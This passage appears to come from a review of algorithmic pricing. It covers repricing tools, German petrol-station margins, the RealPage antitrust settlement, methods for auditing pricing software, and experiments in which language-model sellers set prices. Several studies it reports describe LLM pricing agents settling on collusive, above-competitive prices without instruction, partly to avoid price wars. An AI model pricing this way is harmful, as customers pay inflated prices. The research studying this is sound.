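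Calzolari and Hanspach also point out that a small seller could use a cheap fixed rule to follow the prices of a rival with better software. The rival would pay for the learning, and the small seller would get part of the benefit.

Fast repricing also doesn't show that a product learns, since a fixed rule can change prices just as quickly. Vendors stated a repricing speed for 50 products. They promised "instant" changes for 21 of them, and the median was 30 changes an hour. Higher speed would help a bot that does learn, but at 30 rounds an hour, Calvano and colleagues' bots on middle settings would still have needed about three years to settle. Marketplaces can also limit how often sellers change prices.

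### Fixed rules that look like learning

Software that only follows a rule can also produce price patterns that resemble experiments or learned cooperation. One vendor, BQool, offers an "oscillate" strategy that keeps undercutting other sellers until it reaches a minimum price, then returns to a high one. A seller might start at 20 euros, follow its rivals down to 15 and jump back to 20. Calzolari and Hanspach compare this to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, since the seller punishes price cuts but does not let a price war last forever.

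Such rules can change prices across a whole market. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, estimates that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they start using repricing tools, and that market prices fall by about 10%. Vendors responded by designing "resetting" strategies and building them into the software. These strategies regularly raise prices to encourage competitors to follow, and the study found them effective. A recovery in prices after the initial fall therefore doesn't show that the algorithms in this market gradually learned to cooperate.

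### What competition authorities have asked

Official studies have mostly clarified the categories of software and say less about how common each one is. The French and German competition authorities' 2019 joint study *Algorithms and Competition* classified algorithms by whether they are fixed or self-learning and, separately, by whether a person can work out their strategy by reading the code. These distinctions are easy to confuse, but a neural network that its developer froze before release is hard to read and doesn't learn, while the pricing bot's table is easy to read and changes after every sale.

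Canada's Competition Bureau distinguishes between rules-based and AI-driven algorithms in a way that could confuse readers about whether the data or the program changes. The Bureau uses "reinforcement learning" to mean the continuous updating of data, whereas researchers normally use the term for methods that change a program's parameters. A survey that used the Bureau's description might therefore count a program as a learner even if it only feeds yesterday's sales into an unchanged formula.

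The Bureau did not claim to know which kind is more common, and in its June 2025 consultation it asked the public whether firms use AI-driven algorithms more than rules-based ones. Estimates of how many sellers use pricing software do not show which kind they use. Calzolari and Hanspach cite research suggesting that more than half of the sellers on Bol.com, a large Dutch and Belgian marketplace, might use such software. But that research measures automation, and it shows that simple rules can produce the price patterns typical of algorithms.

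### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence that pricing software may have learned in a real market comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020) studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The stations must report every price change to a public database, but no public record shows which of them bought the software. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

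A station might buy the software when its owner already expects margins to change, so a change in margins after adoption may not be due to the software. To reduce this problem, the team used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, because a brand's head office is less likely to base its decision on conditions around a single station.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. This is good evidence that the software affected competition, because better demand forecasting alone should also have helped stations without rivals.

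Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the pricing bots learned while in use. If the software had come with a rule for keeping prices high, margins could have risen almost at once, but bots that had to discover such a strategy by trial and error would need time.

It also fits other explanations. The vendor could have used the first year's data to train a better version, in which case the learning happened through the vendor's updates. Station managers could have spent the year working out which settings earned more. An owner could also have switched on a feature like BQool's resetting strategy after a period of low margins. Calzolari and Hanspach point out that the researchers had no information about the algorithms' characteristics, so the price data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

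Setting one price every 15 minutes gives about 35,000 rounds a year, far fewer than the table-based bots needed in simulations and fewer than even Frick's faster algorithm used. If the stations' software learned to cooperate in live use within a year, it must have used a quicker method or started from extensive training, but no public evidence shows which.

### RealPage's training and runtime

A US antitrust case gives a closer view of one vendor, RealPage, the largest American provider of software that recommends rents to owners and managers of apartment buildings. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage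 did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to the local broadcaster WSOC-TV, and North Carolina's own case against the company continued.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, distinguishes *model training* from *runtime operation*. Model training is any analysis of data that creates or adjusts a model to improve its predictions. Runtime operation is using the software to recommend a price for a particular property. This is close to the distinction between changing a model's parameters and changing its inputs.

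RealPage's newest product, AI Revenue Management, uses three trained models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, before and after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. The government alleged that RealPage usually retrained these models three or four times a year and applied them every night to fresh data from each property. If so, the models did not change between retrainings, though the recommended rents could still change daily.

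The product also contains fixed rules. For example, a "sold-out guardrail" raises the recommended rent when a landlord has let its target number of flats of a given type. A single product can thus combine fixed rules with trained models, and a label such as "self-learning" would describe neither accurately.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits on the two phases:

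| Confidential data from other landlords | While the software runs | When RealPage trains a model |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Not allowed, with two exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Rents | Not allowed, with the same exceptions | Allowed only for the model that predicts renewals after an offer |
| Location | Borrowed data must come from another urban area | Existing models may distinguish states; new ones may not distinguish areas within the country |

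The first exception permits the use of another owner's data for a building with less than two years of records, if that building's owner has no comparable building. The second covers data from market surveys that RealPage conducted up to 30 September 2024.

Suppose a tenant signs a 12-month lease on 1 June 2026. The software can use that lease the same night when it recommends rents for the landlord's other flats. RealPage cannot use it to train a model for competing landlords until June 2027, and the lease can affect their rents only after the next retraining. A 15-month lease would extend the wait to September 2027. The judgment limits the wait for longer leases by treating leases in a database copy that is at least 16 months old as no longer active. The Justice Department chose this cut-off because only about 7% of US leases last longer than 12 months.

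Under the settlement, RealPage can therefore still improve its models with confidential data from many landlords, but only once the data is at least a year old. The age limit does not apply to public information such as advertised rents. A landlord's own recent leases can still affect the rents recommended to that landlord.

The boundary between training and runtime operation is less clear for one part of the software. To estimate how many leases a building would gain or lose at each rent, the software uses a "market response curve", which the judgment defines as a price elasticity model. Fitting this curve to new leases seems to meet the judgment's definition of training, because it adjusts a model, but the Justice Department discusses the data used for the curve under runtime operation. If the software stores the curve and adjusts it as leases arrive, it is learning online. If it instead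 recalculates the curve every night from the full record, it works more like a frozen model reading a sales log, though it could recommend the same rents.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that comments on competition policy, separately questioned how much information about competitors RealPage may still use at runtime if landlords enter it themselves. The judgment bars RealPage from training on such information or passing it to other landlords, but its main runtime ban does not cover it. The Justice Department considered eight public comments and continued to support the terms (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026).

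The case is much better evidence about one company than an advertisement, though much of the account comes from the government's side of a lawsuit that never went to trial. Feedback in this market is also unusually slow. A flat may get a new tenant once a year, so a landlord's software gets far fewer results from each unit than an online shop's software gets from a popular phone case.

### What an audit would have to record

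An auditor could tell whether a price changed because of new inputs or new parameters by keeping dated copies of the software and running the same data through them. Suppose a shop's software charged 20 euros for an item in March and 22 in June, although the rival's price and the shop's stock were the same on both dates. The auditor runs both copies on the complete March inputs, including the sales log. If both charge 20, the increase came from something else in the June inputs, such as the season or recent sales. If the June copy charges 22, something stored in the software has changed.

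The auditor could then check the vendor's version history for an update between the two dates, and the user's settings log for any rule edits. If there were none, the software probably changed itself. If the software sets prices partly at random, the auditor would need to repeat each replay many times and compare the averages.

A second replay is necessary for software that adapts through its context. Here the auditor uses one copy and changes only the sales log.

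| Product | March and June copies, same inputs | One copy, different sales logs | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Same price | Same price, unless a rule uses past sales | No change in rules |
| Frozen model that reads a log | Same price | Prices may differ | No change in weights |
| Model that the vendor retrains | Prices may differ | Depends on the design | A new release |
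| Bot that updates itself | Prices may differ | Depends on what it reads | Changed parameters without a release |

These tests would show which part of the software changed, but would not measure the learning rule that changed it. To measure that rule, the auditor could start two identical copies in a simulated market, report higher profits from a given price to only one of them, and record how quickly their later prices diverge. Repeating the test with rival products would show whether they differ in a learning disposition such as speed of adaptation, as they must for competition to select for it.

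The RealPage settlement provides some of the access that such an audit requires. A court-appointed monitor, serving for three years, can inspect the software's code, a plain-language description of its steps, and documents on how RealPage trains the models and how the software sets prices. The Justice Department can also request documents describing changes to these processes. Code and descriptions may not be enough for a replay, because the auditor would also need the parameters and inputs from each date. The public may not learn the results, because the Justice Department and the monitor must keep what they obtain, including the monitor's reports, within the executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure.

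## Whether language-model sellers follow an identifiable learning rule

Researchers have to infer a language-model seller's learning rule from how its prices respond to results, because the rule isn't written in code the way a Q-learning bot's learning rate is. If the inferred rule also predicts what the seller does in new runs and against new rivals, then its in-context adaptation has a stable form that could count as a trait. If the rule changes with the details of the deployment, an owner who copies the model may not copy its way of learning.

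### The experiment that later studies copied

Most work on this question borrows its design from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put two GPT-4 sellers into the logit pricing game for 300 periods. They prompted each seller to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Before each decision, a seller read a record of recent periods and the short plans and insights it had written earlier. The sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, though small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. Their plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

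High prices alone aren't enough to identify a learning rule, because a seller that started with a high price and never changed it could end up charging the same as one that learned from its profits to charge more.

### One model in two setups

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested one model in several deployment setups and then tried to write down the rule it followed in one of them. In their main market, two firms sell identical goods, and the cheaper one serves all 1,000 buyers. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers pay at most 0.36. A list of 21 prices covers this range in steps of 0.013, and the three lowest count as competitive. The two main setups both used Gemini 3 Flash:

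| | Raw-history seller | Summary seller |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Each of the last 100 periods, with the rival's prices | A line of statistics for each price, covering the last 75 periods, without the rival's prices |
| What it writes | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices |
| How often it decides | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise long-run profit | Choose prices that perform well |

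Both sellers also read their own earlier notes. The summary seller's software draws a price from its probabilities in each of the next 25 periods, so a contest of 2,000 periods needs only 80 calls to the model.

The summary seller played ten such contests against each of four standard learners: Exp3, UCB, PPO and a bandit algorithm called BM-RM. On average it earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit. It did so mainly by undercutting its rival, charging the lower price 57% to 60% of the time in the last 200 periods.

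The language model's rivals were still far from finished learning when the contests ended. At one price every 15 minutes, the contests lasted the equivalent of three weeks. When Bichler and colleagues let standard learners play each other, bandit algorithms needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle at competitive prices, or about three to 285 years at the same rate. In the simulations by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, most bandit algorithms needed only a few rounds. The longer times are probably due in part to a strict criterion, which required the average price to reach the competitive region and stay there.

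The comparison also favours the language model in two ways. The Exp3 seller chose a price at random in 30% of periods throughout the contest, and the BM-RM seller did so in half of them. The language model could also use the fact that prices have an order. If nobody buys at 0.20, nobody will buy at 0.25, but a standard bandit algorithm has to try both prices to find this out. Some of the profit advantage may therefore come from using the order of prices rather than from a better way of learning from profit.

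The raw-history language-model seller adapted quickly to simple rivals. One rival raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. From the third period on, the language model matched this price exactly, so both sellers kept selling and reached the ceiling of 0.36 by period 21. But the language model lost to coin betting, an algorithm that uses the rival's price to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned. Coin betting kept its price one or two steps below the language model's and took 71% of combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model stopped charging high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. Each of these results comes from a single run.

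### A formula for the summary seller

To find the summary seller's rule, the researchers had another language model search its notes and decisions for recurring patterns. They then turned the patterns into an algorithm that they call *downward-biased belief search*. It numbers the prices from 0 to 20 and gives each price $k$ a score:

$$S_k = v_k - \beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k - \beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k-m)_+$$

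- The value $v_k$ tracks recent profit at price $k$, as a share of the largest possible profit, 260. After each period at that price, the new value is 82% the latest result and 18% the old value. The figure of 82% plays the same part as a Q-learning bot's learning rate, and it is very high.
- The term $\phi_k$ tracks how often price $k$ has recently failed to sell. Its fitted weight, $\beta_{\text{fail}}$, is only 0.018, so it hardly matters. A price that fails to sell already has a low $v_k$.
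- The last term counts how many steps price $k$ lies above $m$, the price the seller charged most often in the last 25 periods. It is zero for $m$ and for lower prices. The fitted penalty, $\beta_{\text{loc}}$, is 0.096 per step.

Suppose the seller has mostly charged 0.165, and that it has taken the whole market whenever it charged 0.152, 0.165 or 0.178. Its profits at these prices are 52, 65 and 78, so $v$ is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The highest price has earned the most, but the penalty cuts its score to 0.204, so 0.165 scores best. Moving one step up adds at most 0.05 to $v$ but incurs a penalty of 0.096, which is why the price tends to drift downwards under this rule.

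The algorithm turns the scores into probabilities and mixes in some exploration and some habit:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = w\,\sigma_{\text{recent}} + (1-w)\left[(1-\rho)\,\text{softmax}(S/\tau) + \rho\,u\right]$$

The softmax makes each price's probability proportional to $e^{S_k/\tau}$. With $\tau$ at its fitted value of 0.049, the price of 0.178 in the example gets about 39% as much probability as 0.165. The distribution $u$ is uniform over the four prices just above $m$, and $\rho$, at 0.18, sets how much the seller explores them. The term $\sigma_{\text{recent}}$ is a record of the seller's own recent prices. Its weight $w$ is between 0.55 and 0.60, so more than half of each new decision continues the seller's earlier behavior.

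The researchers fitted one set of parameters for the formula to seven kinds of contest at once, including contests against a copy of the same seller, the standard learners and a firm that always priced at cost. They left out one of ten random seeds at a time and tested the formula on that seed's runs.

The formula's forecasts of the seller's next set of probabilities were off by 4.9% of the price range on average, or about one price step. A forecast that the seller would repeat its recent prices did equally well, because the seller's average price moved by less than a step at 78% of decisions. At the remaining decisions, the formula's error was 10.7%, compared with 12.1% for the forecast of no change.

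In the more demanding test, the formula set prices in place of the language model for a whole contest. Over 70 contests, the formula's final average price differed from the language model's by 0.020, or one and a half steps. The best alternative rule, which always undercut the rival's last price by one step, was off by 0.033. A seller that only repeated its recent prices was off by 0.074. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers added the habit term after seeing an earlier version of the formula undercut its rivals too often, but they set the term's weight without using the results of these contests.

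This is good evidence that the summary seller has a stable learning rule, because the same numbers worked against several different rivals. The rule has separate settings for speed, exploration and habit, much like a programmed bot. However, Bichler and colleagues picked this setup from ten candidates because it scored best on measures of learning quality in trial games, so other setups may be harder to describe with a short formula.

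### Whether the rule learns well

A seller's *regret* is how much less it earns than it would have earned by always charging the best single price against the same rival prices. For the no-regret sellers in Collina and colleagues' model, average regret per period shrinks towards zero.

Bichler and colleagues prove that their formula offers no such guarantee. Against a rival that always charges 0.36, the best reply is 0.347. But the softmax gives every price some probability, so the formula sometimes charges much lower prices, and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of periods. Any rule that never stops exploring has this weakness. They also prove that a version whose exploration decreases toward zero can get stuck at a less profitable price. If a rival charges 0.347 for a while, the seller may settle on 0.334. If the rival then moves up to 0.36, the seller may stay at 0.334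 forever and earn 13 less per period than it would at 0.347.

Such failures may be rare in practice. When the summary seller competed against the four standard learners, its regret was lower than theirs by an average of about 17 per period.

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured regret in language models directly, without extracting a rule. They tested whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in online-learning problems and repeated games, and found cases in which pre-trained models' regret grew linearly. They also designed a training objective based on regret and showed that transformers trained on it can work as online learning algorithms. A developer could therefore try to train a better learning rule into a model before freezing it.

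### Which changes of setup move prices

The formula does not describe the raw-history seller, and Bichler and colleagues give no other formula that does. To find out why the two sellers behave so differently, they started with the raw-history seller in the logit market and changed its setup piece by piece. In each test, a seller played a copy of itself. The table shows the average price at the end of five runs, on a scale where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

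| Setup | Price index |
|---|---|
| Raw-history seller | 97% |
| Chooses from a fixed list of prices | 109% |
| Writes probabilities for a fixed list of prices | 107% |
| Cannot see the rival's price | 56% |
| Reads a summary instead of the raw history | 53% |
| Reads a summary and cannot see the rival's price | 31% |
| The same, and writes probabilities | 24% |
| The same, and decides only every 50 periods | 14% |

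The information a seller could read mattered far more than the form of its answer. A seller that saw the raw results of only the last five periods still kept prices high, so shortening the history did not have the same effect as summarizing it. The exact figures are uncertain. When the sellers could not see each other's prices, individual runs ended between about 25% and 93%.

In the main market, 94% of the raw-history seller's notes contained phrases about its rival, such as how the rival might react or how to avoid a price war, compared with 34% of the summary seller's notes. Phrases about which of the seller's own prices had sold or failed appeared in 21% of the raw-history seller's notes and 98% of the summary seller's. Notes are weak evidence of how a model reaches its decisions, but these are consistent with the prices. The model responds to its rival when given raw data on that rival,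 but searches for a profitable price when given only a summary of its own results.

Hiding the rival's price does not always lead to competition, though. In one run, a raw-history seller faced a seller that read summaries without its rival's price. The raw-history seller kept returning to high prices, and the other seller learned from its own sales that it could charge a little less and still do well. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, about twice the highest competitive price.

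The goal stated in the prompt can also change how a seller adapts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts to set how far ahead sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 should look. Two patient sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price, and two short-sighted ones charged roughly the competitive price. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when a patient seller was paired with a short-sighted one, and 7% above it when two patient sellers had unequal access to data on past prices. A sentence in a prompt can thus serve the same purpose as the weight on future profit in a Q-learning bot, and an owner can edit it in seconds.

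### Different models in the same setup

If the setup alone determined the learning rule, changing the model would make little difference. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with a shortened version of the prompt from Fish and colleagues. Four sellers competed in a logit market for 200 periods. Each received a table of the last 20 periods and its own notes, which were limited to 40 words for a plan and 40 for an insight. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times.

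When all four sellers used the same model, the collusion index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers earned no collusive profit because their prices never settled and drifted above the monopoly level, where they lost customers, not because they competed. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek consistently earned the largest share of the profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

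A profit ranking that stays the same against different rivals suggests that each model has lasting tendencies in this setup, but these may not all be part of a learning rule. A high opening price is part of the policy a model starts with, while a weak response to undercutting affects how it adapts to experience. Profit shares alone can't distinguish between these two kinds of tendency.

Other comparisons suggest that differences between models depend on the details of the setup. Keppo and colleagues found that a seller using a 32-billion-parameter model and one using a 14-billion-parameter model kept prices about as high as two equal sellers did, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which a seller that read the raw history competed with a similar seller that read summaries, and both could see each other's prices. With Gemini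 3 Flash, the seller that read summaries took 86% of the profit. With GPT-5.6 Terra and its reasoning turned off, the two split the profit equally. With the same model's reasoning set to medium, the seller that read the raw history took 96%. Each result came from a single run, and turning on reasoning also changed how the model sampled its answers, but the results show that knowing which model a seller uses may be of little help in predicting its behaviour.

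### Sellers that keep meeting the same rival

A learning rule might also respond differently to one familiar rival than to a series of new ones. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned sellers either to keep the same rival or to change rivals regularly. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set its prices, so the main result is not a finding about language models.

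Keeping the same rival raised the collusion index by an average of 27 percentage points over training (95% confidence interval 20 to 35). A Q-learning table without a language model showed the same effect in all 25 further tests. The effect also did not change in the one condition where the researchers removed the language model's influence on prices. The finding is therefore strong evidence about Q-learning, but it provides no evidence about in-context adaptation.

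A separate, exploratory experiment used language models that set prices from a prompt, without training on the game. Two Qwen2.5 models earned more when their rival stayed the same than when it changed, in all 16 sets of runs where the prompt left out the rival's price. When the prompt included that price, the effect was inconsistent. For the smaller Qwen model, about half the effect remained when each seller could see only its older rounds with its current rival. Under the same prompt, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not their rivals changed, as a seller with a simple fixed policy would.

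### What a seller can learn without new weights

Even a stable in-context rule may fail to pick up some kinds of change. Harrington and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in their July 2026 benchmark, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. In one task, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia from month to month. A method that rewrote the prompt learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, learned some of the new facts without this loss.

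Another task is closer to a seller's problem because its feedback is noisy. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Prompt-based methods did poorly on later years, and the rewritten prompts filled up with general advice about financial analysis. Reinforcement learning also did badly because the reward was unreliable. A method that trained the weights while keeping them close to the previous version did best, with about 62% accuracy on later years. A seller that draws lessons from a few good or bad weekends could make the same mistake as the prompt-based methods, although the benchmark did not test pricing.

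*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) was much more favourable to context. It tested Qwen3.5-9B on series of related tasks, such as bug fixes in one software project or queries for one database. The context held records of earlier attempts instead of rewritten instructions. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks without adaptation, 37.0% with weight updates alone, 49.4% with the best context method alone, and 51.6% with both. The weakness that Harrington and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to rewritten prompts rather than to context in general.

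What the frozen model learned also depended on which attempts stayed in its context. On file-management tasks, it succeeded about 78% of the time when the context included only successful attempts, and 63% to 67% of the time when the context could also include failures. On software bugs, keeping failures helped slightly, so the best memory policy for the same weights depended on the task.

Training can change how a model uses its context. When Mirtaheri and colleagues put past attempts in a model's context, it increasingly submitted database queries without testing them first. When they also updated its weights, it gradually resumed testing its queries, while still saving time on other tasks by reusing what it had seen before. A new model release could similarly change a seller's learning rule, even if its owner kept the same prompt and log.

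### Comparing successive versions

The formula for the summary seller shows that in-context adaptation can have a compact and predictable form. But behavior changes with both the weights and the deployment setup, so the way a seller adapts is a trait of the two together. Gemini 3 Flash learns fast when it reads a summary of its own results every 25 periods, but this evidence doesn't show that Gemini is a fast learner in general.

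Bichler and colleagues fitted their formula to only one model, so nobody knows whether the fitted values would stay the same after an update. Researchers could test this by running the same setup many times on each new release and refitting the formula. Suppose the weight on the latest result were 0.82 in one version, 0.80 in the next, and 0.50 in a rival developer's model, with repeated runs varying by about 0.03. The weight would then differ between developers and persist across versions, which is the correlation between parent and offspring that Lewontin required for selection. If it instead fell from 0.82 to 0.50 between two releases by the same developer, an owner who had chosen the first release because it adjusted quickly could lose that advantage with the update.

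The tests would also have to cover several setups, because one version might learn faster than its predecessor from summaries but more slowly from raw history. Researchers would need to run the tests before the provider withdraws the older version.

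## Whether selection can act on a learning rule apart from the policy it produces

An owner who compares two sellers sees their profits, which are only indirect evidence of their learning rules. Two bots with identical tables but different learning rates earn the same profit at first against identical rivals. Selection can separate them only once their tables differ enough to affect profit.

A learning rate can also spread without being useful. If the first bot to reach a good table happened to have a rate of 0.5, owners who copied the whole bot would copy that rate too, even if 0.05 would have worked just as well. To find out whether a rule has its own advantage, researchers have to compare rules that start from the same policies, or run the comparison long enough that the starting policies stop mattering.

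### Selfish learning and team learning

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compared two learning rules in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player's strategy was its set of chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Both kinds of learner began with random strategies. At each step, a learner considered a slightly altered strategy and worked out how it would do against the other player's current strategy.

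A selfish learner adopted the change if it raised its own payoff. A learner using the alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", sometimes accepted only changes that raised the players' total payoff, and otherwise accepted only changes that narrowed the gap between their payoffs. It applied the second rule more often when the gap was wider.

In the main case, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. The researchers ran each of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners until neither player had adopted a new strategy for 10,000 steps. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. When a team learner replaced one of the selfish learners, most pairs ended up cooperating.

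When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. This result requires both goals, a high total and equal payoffs. A learner that pursued only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that pursued only fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

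McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete in a population. If $x$ is the share of team learners, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(f_F - f_S)$$

where $f_F$ and $f_S$ are the average payoffs of team and selfish learners after $n$ learning steps, given the current mix. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won from any starting mix, because team learners had paid for their early cooperation and got little back. With somewhat more steps, the winner depended on which rule was already common. Beyond about 60 steps, team learners took over even from a starting share of one in a thousand. Selfish learning therefore wins if learning rules change about as fast as strategies, and loses if they change much more slowly.

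A rough conversion suggests that real owners might not wait long enough. Each payoff in the model is an average over a repeated game of about 1,000 rounds, which would take more than ten days if sellers set a price every 15 minutes. Twenty learning steps would take about seven months and 60 about 20 months, so owners who compared their bots every quarter would favour selfish learning. Sellers could shorten these times by testing strategies in simulation. But a team learner also has to know its rival's profit, which a seller usually cannot see. In a pricing market, the players' "cooperation" would also mean high prices for customers.

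Selfish learning also survived in some games where selfish pairs reached the highest total payoff, even if they divided it unequally. The model is good evidence that selection can act on whose payoff a learner pursues, since both rules started from the same random strategies. It is weaker evidence about which rule would eventually prevail, because the population contained only two rules.

### Noise as an inherited trait

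Selection can also act on how closely a learner follows its results. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied players who occasionally compare their current action with the alternative. If the current action earns $\pi$ and the alternative would earn $\pi'$, the player switches with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}$$

A player with $\beta$ = 0 ignores payoffs and switches half the time, while one with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the better action. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the exploration schedule of a Q-learning bot.) Offspring inherit $\beta$ with small random changes. Because the players' long-run average payoffs do not depend on their first actions, any lasting difference in payoff between players in the same game comes from $\beta$.

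In most prisoner's dilemmas, $\beta$ kept rising. More sensitive players were better at discovering that defection yields a higher payoff, so the population's average payoff fell as they spread.

In many snowdrift games, $\beta$ stopped rising. In these games, each player wants the other to do a shared job but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. In one example, a player who does the job alone earns 0.1, the other earns 1.5, and both earn nothing if neither does it. When a noisy learner with $\beta$ = 2 is doing the job and reconsiders, it stops with a probability of 45%, while a more sensitive learner with $\beta$ = 16 stops with a probability of 17%. If the noisy learner has stopped, the sensitive one takes over the job with a probability of 83%. The noisy learner therefore spends more time earning 1.5. The population in this game settled at a $\beta$ of about 5.6.

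In some stag hunts, where cooperating together is best but cooperating alone is worst, the population split into a group of very noisy learners and a group of very sensitive ones. Couto and colleagues found stable intermediate levels of noise under four other learning rules as well, though in different games. A more precise learner therefore has no general advantage, even when precision carries no direct penalty.

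### Rivals that teach

The noisy player in the snowdrift game does well because its rival responds so reliably. A more general result about such rivals concerns *uncoupled* learning rules, which may use a player's own payoffs and everyone's past actions but not the other players' payoffs. Most pricing bots fit this description. Game theorists had found uncoupled rules that, in every finite game, lead players to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their action alone. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) proved that no such rule is stable if players can choose their rules.

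The proof uses a small example that can be read as two firms deciding how much to produce. The table gives the first firm's profit, then its rival's.

| | Rival produces little | Rival produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| First firm produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| First firm produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The first firm earns more from medium output whatever its rival does, and the rival's best reply is also medium output. Each earns 13 in this equilibrium. A second market differs only in the first firm's profits from high output, which are 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9. There the first firm does best with high output, and its rival with low output.

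The rival's own profits are the same in both markets, so its learning rule works the same way in both. The first firm can therefore behave in the first market as it would in the second. Its rival then learns to produce little, which raises the first firm's profit from 13 to 15 and lowers the rival's to 7. In a population where everyone used the same uncoupled rule, a few firms that "taught" their rivals in this way would earn more on average and could spread.

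Schipper describes an experiment in which a participant exploited a program that always chose the best reply to its opponent's last output. By repeating a cycle of four outputs, the participant earned more than a firm could by committing to the single most profitable output.

In the two-firm example, a policy of always producing a lot could be enough to teach a rival that gradually learns its best reply. Selection could then favour a fixed policy because the other firms learn. However, the proof covers only rules that reach equilibrium in every game, and averages their long-run payoffs across many games. A rule designed for one market could still be stable there. Schipper also found exceptions for restricted sets of games, such as those in which each player can find its best action without considering the other player's payoffs.

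### Learning rates combined with trained policies

The closest test of these ideas in a pricing market is *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning bots, which gave them 1,000 policies. They measured how much each policy earned with its training partner and how much it earned against a rival that had calculated the most profitable reply to it. From these results they picked out three kinds of policy:

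- Less collusive policies earned relatively little with their partners and did moderately well against the calculated reply.
- Exploitable collusive policies earned a lot with their partners but little against the calculated reply.
- Robustly collusive policies did well in both tests.

The researchers combined each kind with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, and added a bot that began with a random policy. They had all ten combinations play one another, but never paired a policy with itself or its training partner. The table shows the average profit of the nine trained combinations against an opponent drawn at random from the ten, on the scale of the collusion index. Each cell gives the figures for rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, in that order. The results for 3,000 rounds, or about a month, come from the longer version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*.

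| Starting policy | After 3,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Less collusive | 29.9 / 27.4 / 23.9 | 39.4 / 33.1 / 28.0 |
| Exploitable collusive | 30.8 / 29.9 / 28.5 | 41.0 / 36.1 / 32.6 |
| Robustly collusive | 31.5 / 32.3 / 32.7 | 39.7 / 37.9 / 37.5 |

With the same kind of starting policy, changing only the learning rate changed the score by up to 11 points, so selection by profit could favor some learning rates over others. But the best rate depended on the starting policy. An exploitable policy benefits from fast updating because it has to change before a rival exploits it. A robust policy already copes with a well-prepared rival, and fast updating can overwrite the responses that protect it.

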